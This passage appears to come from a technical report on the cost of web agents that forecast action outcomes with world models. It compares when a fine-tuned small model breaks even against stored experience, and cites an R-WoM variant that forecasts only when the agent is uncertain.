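Collecting data is by far the largest cost, so a team that already has suitable recordings can recover the cost of fine-tuning quickly. After a redesign, the count of actions toward break-even starts again from zero. If the site changes every 90 days and the team has to collect all the data again each time, the agent takes only 9,000 actions between changes, which is too few for the small model to recover its cost.

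The break-even point also depends on how the agent uses its forecasts. The small model breaks even after about 1,000 actions if the agent retrieves raw pages of 3,000 tokens instead of short summaries, and after about 52,000 if the agent forecasts at only a fifth of its steps.

It is realistic for an agent to forecast only occasionally. Mei and colleagues built a version of R-WoM in which the agent proposes several actions only when it is unsure, and a check skips the forecast if the proposed actions are equivalent. This cut the use of the world model by 80–84%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, input tokens fell from 69.0 million to 31.9 million, close to the 29.4 million the agent used without forecasts, while the success rate fell only from 67.8% to 66.4%.

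The calculation leaves out two things that could favour fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter model costs less to run than a large frozen one, and its forecasts may be more accurate once it has been trained on enough data. The calculation also leaves out the engineering time for each redesign, which favours stored experience if someone can correct a few entries instead of managing another training run.
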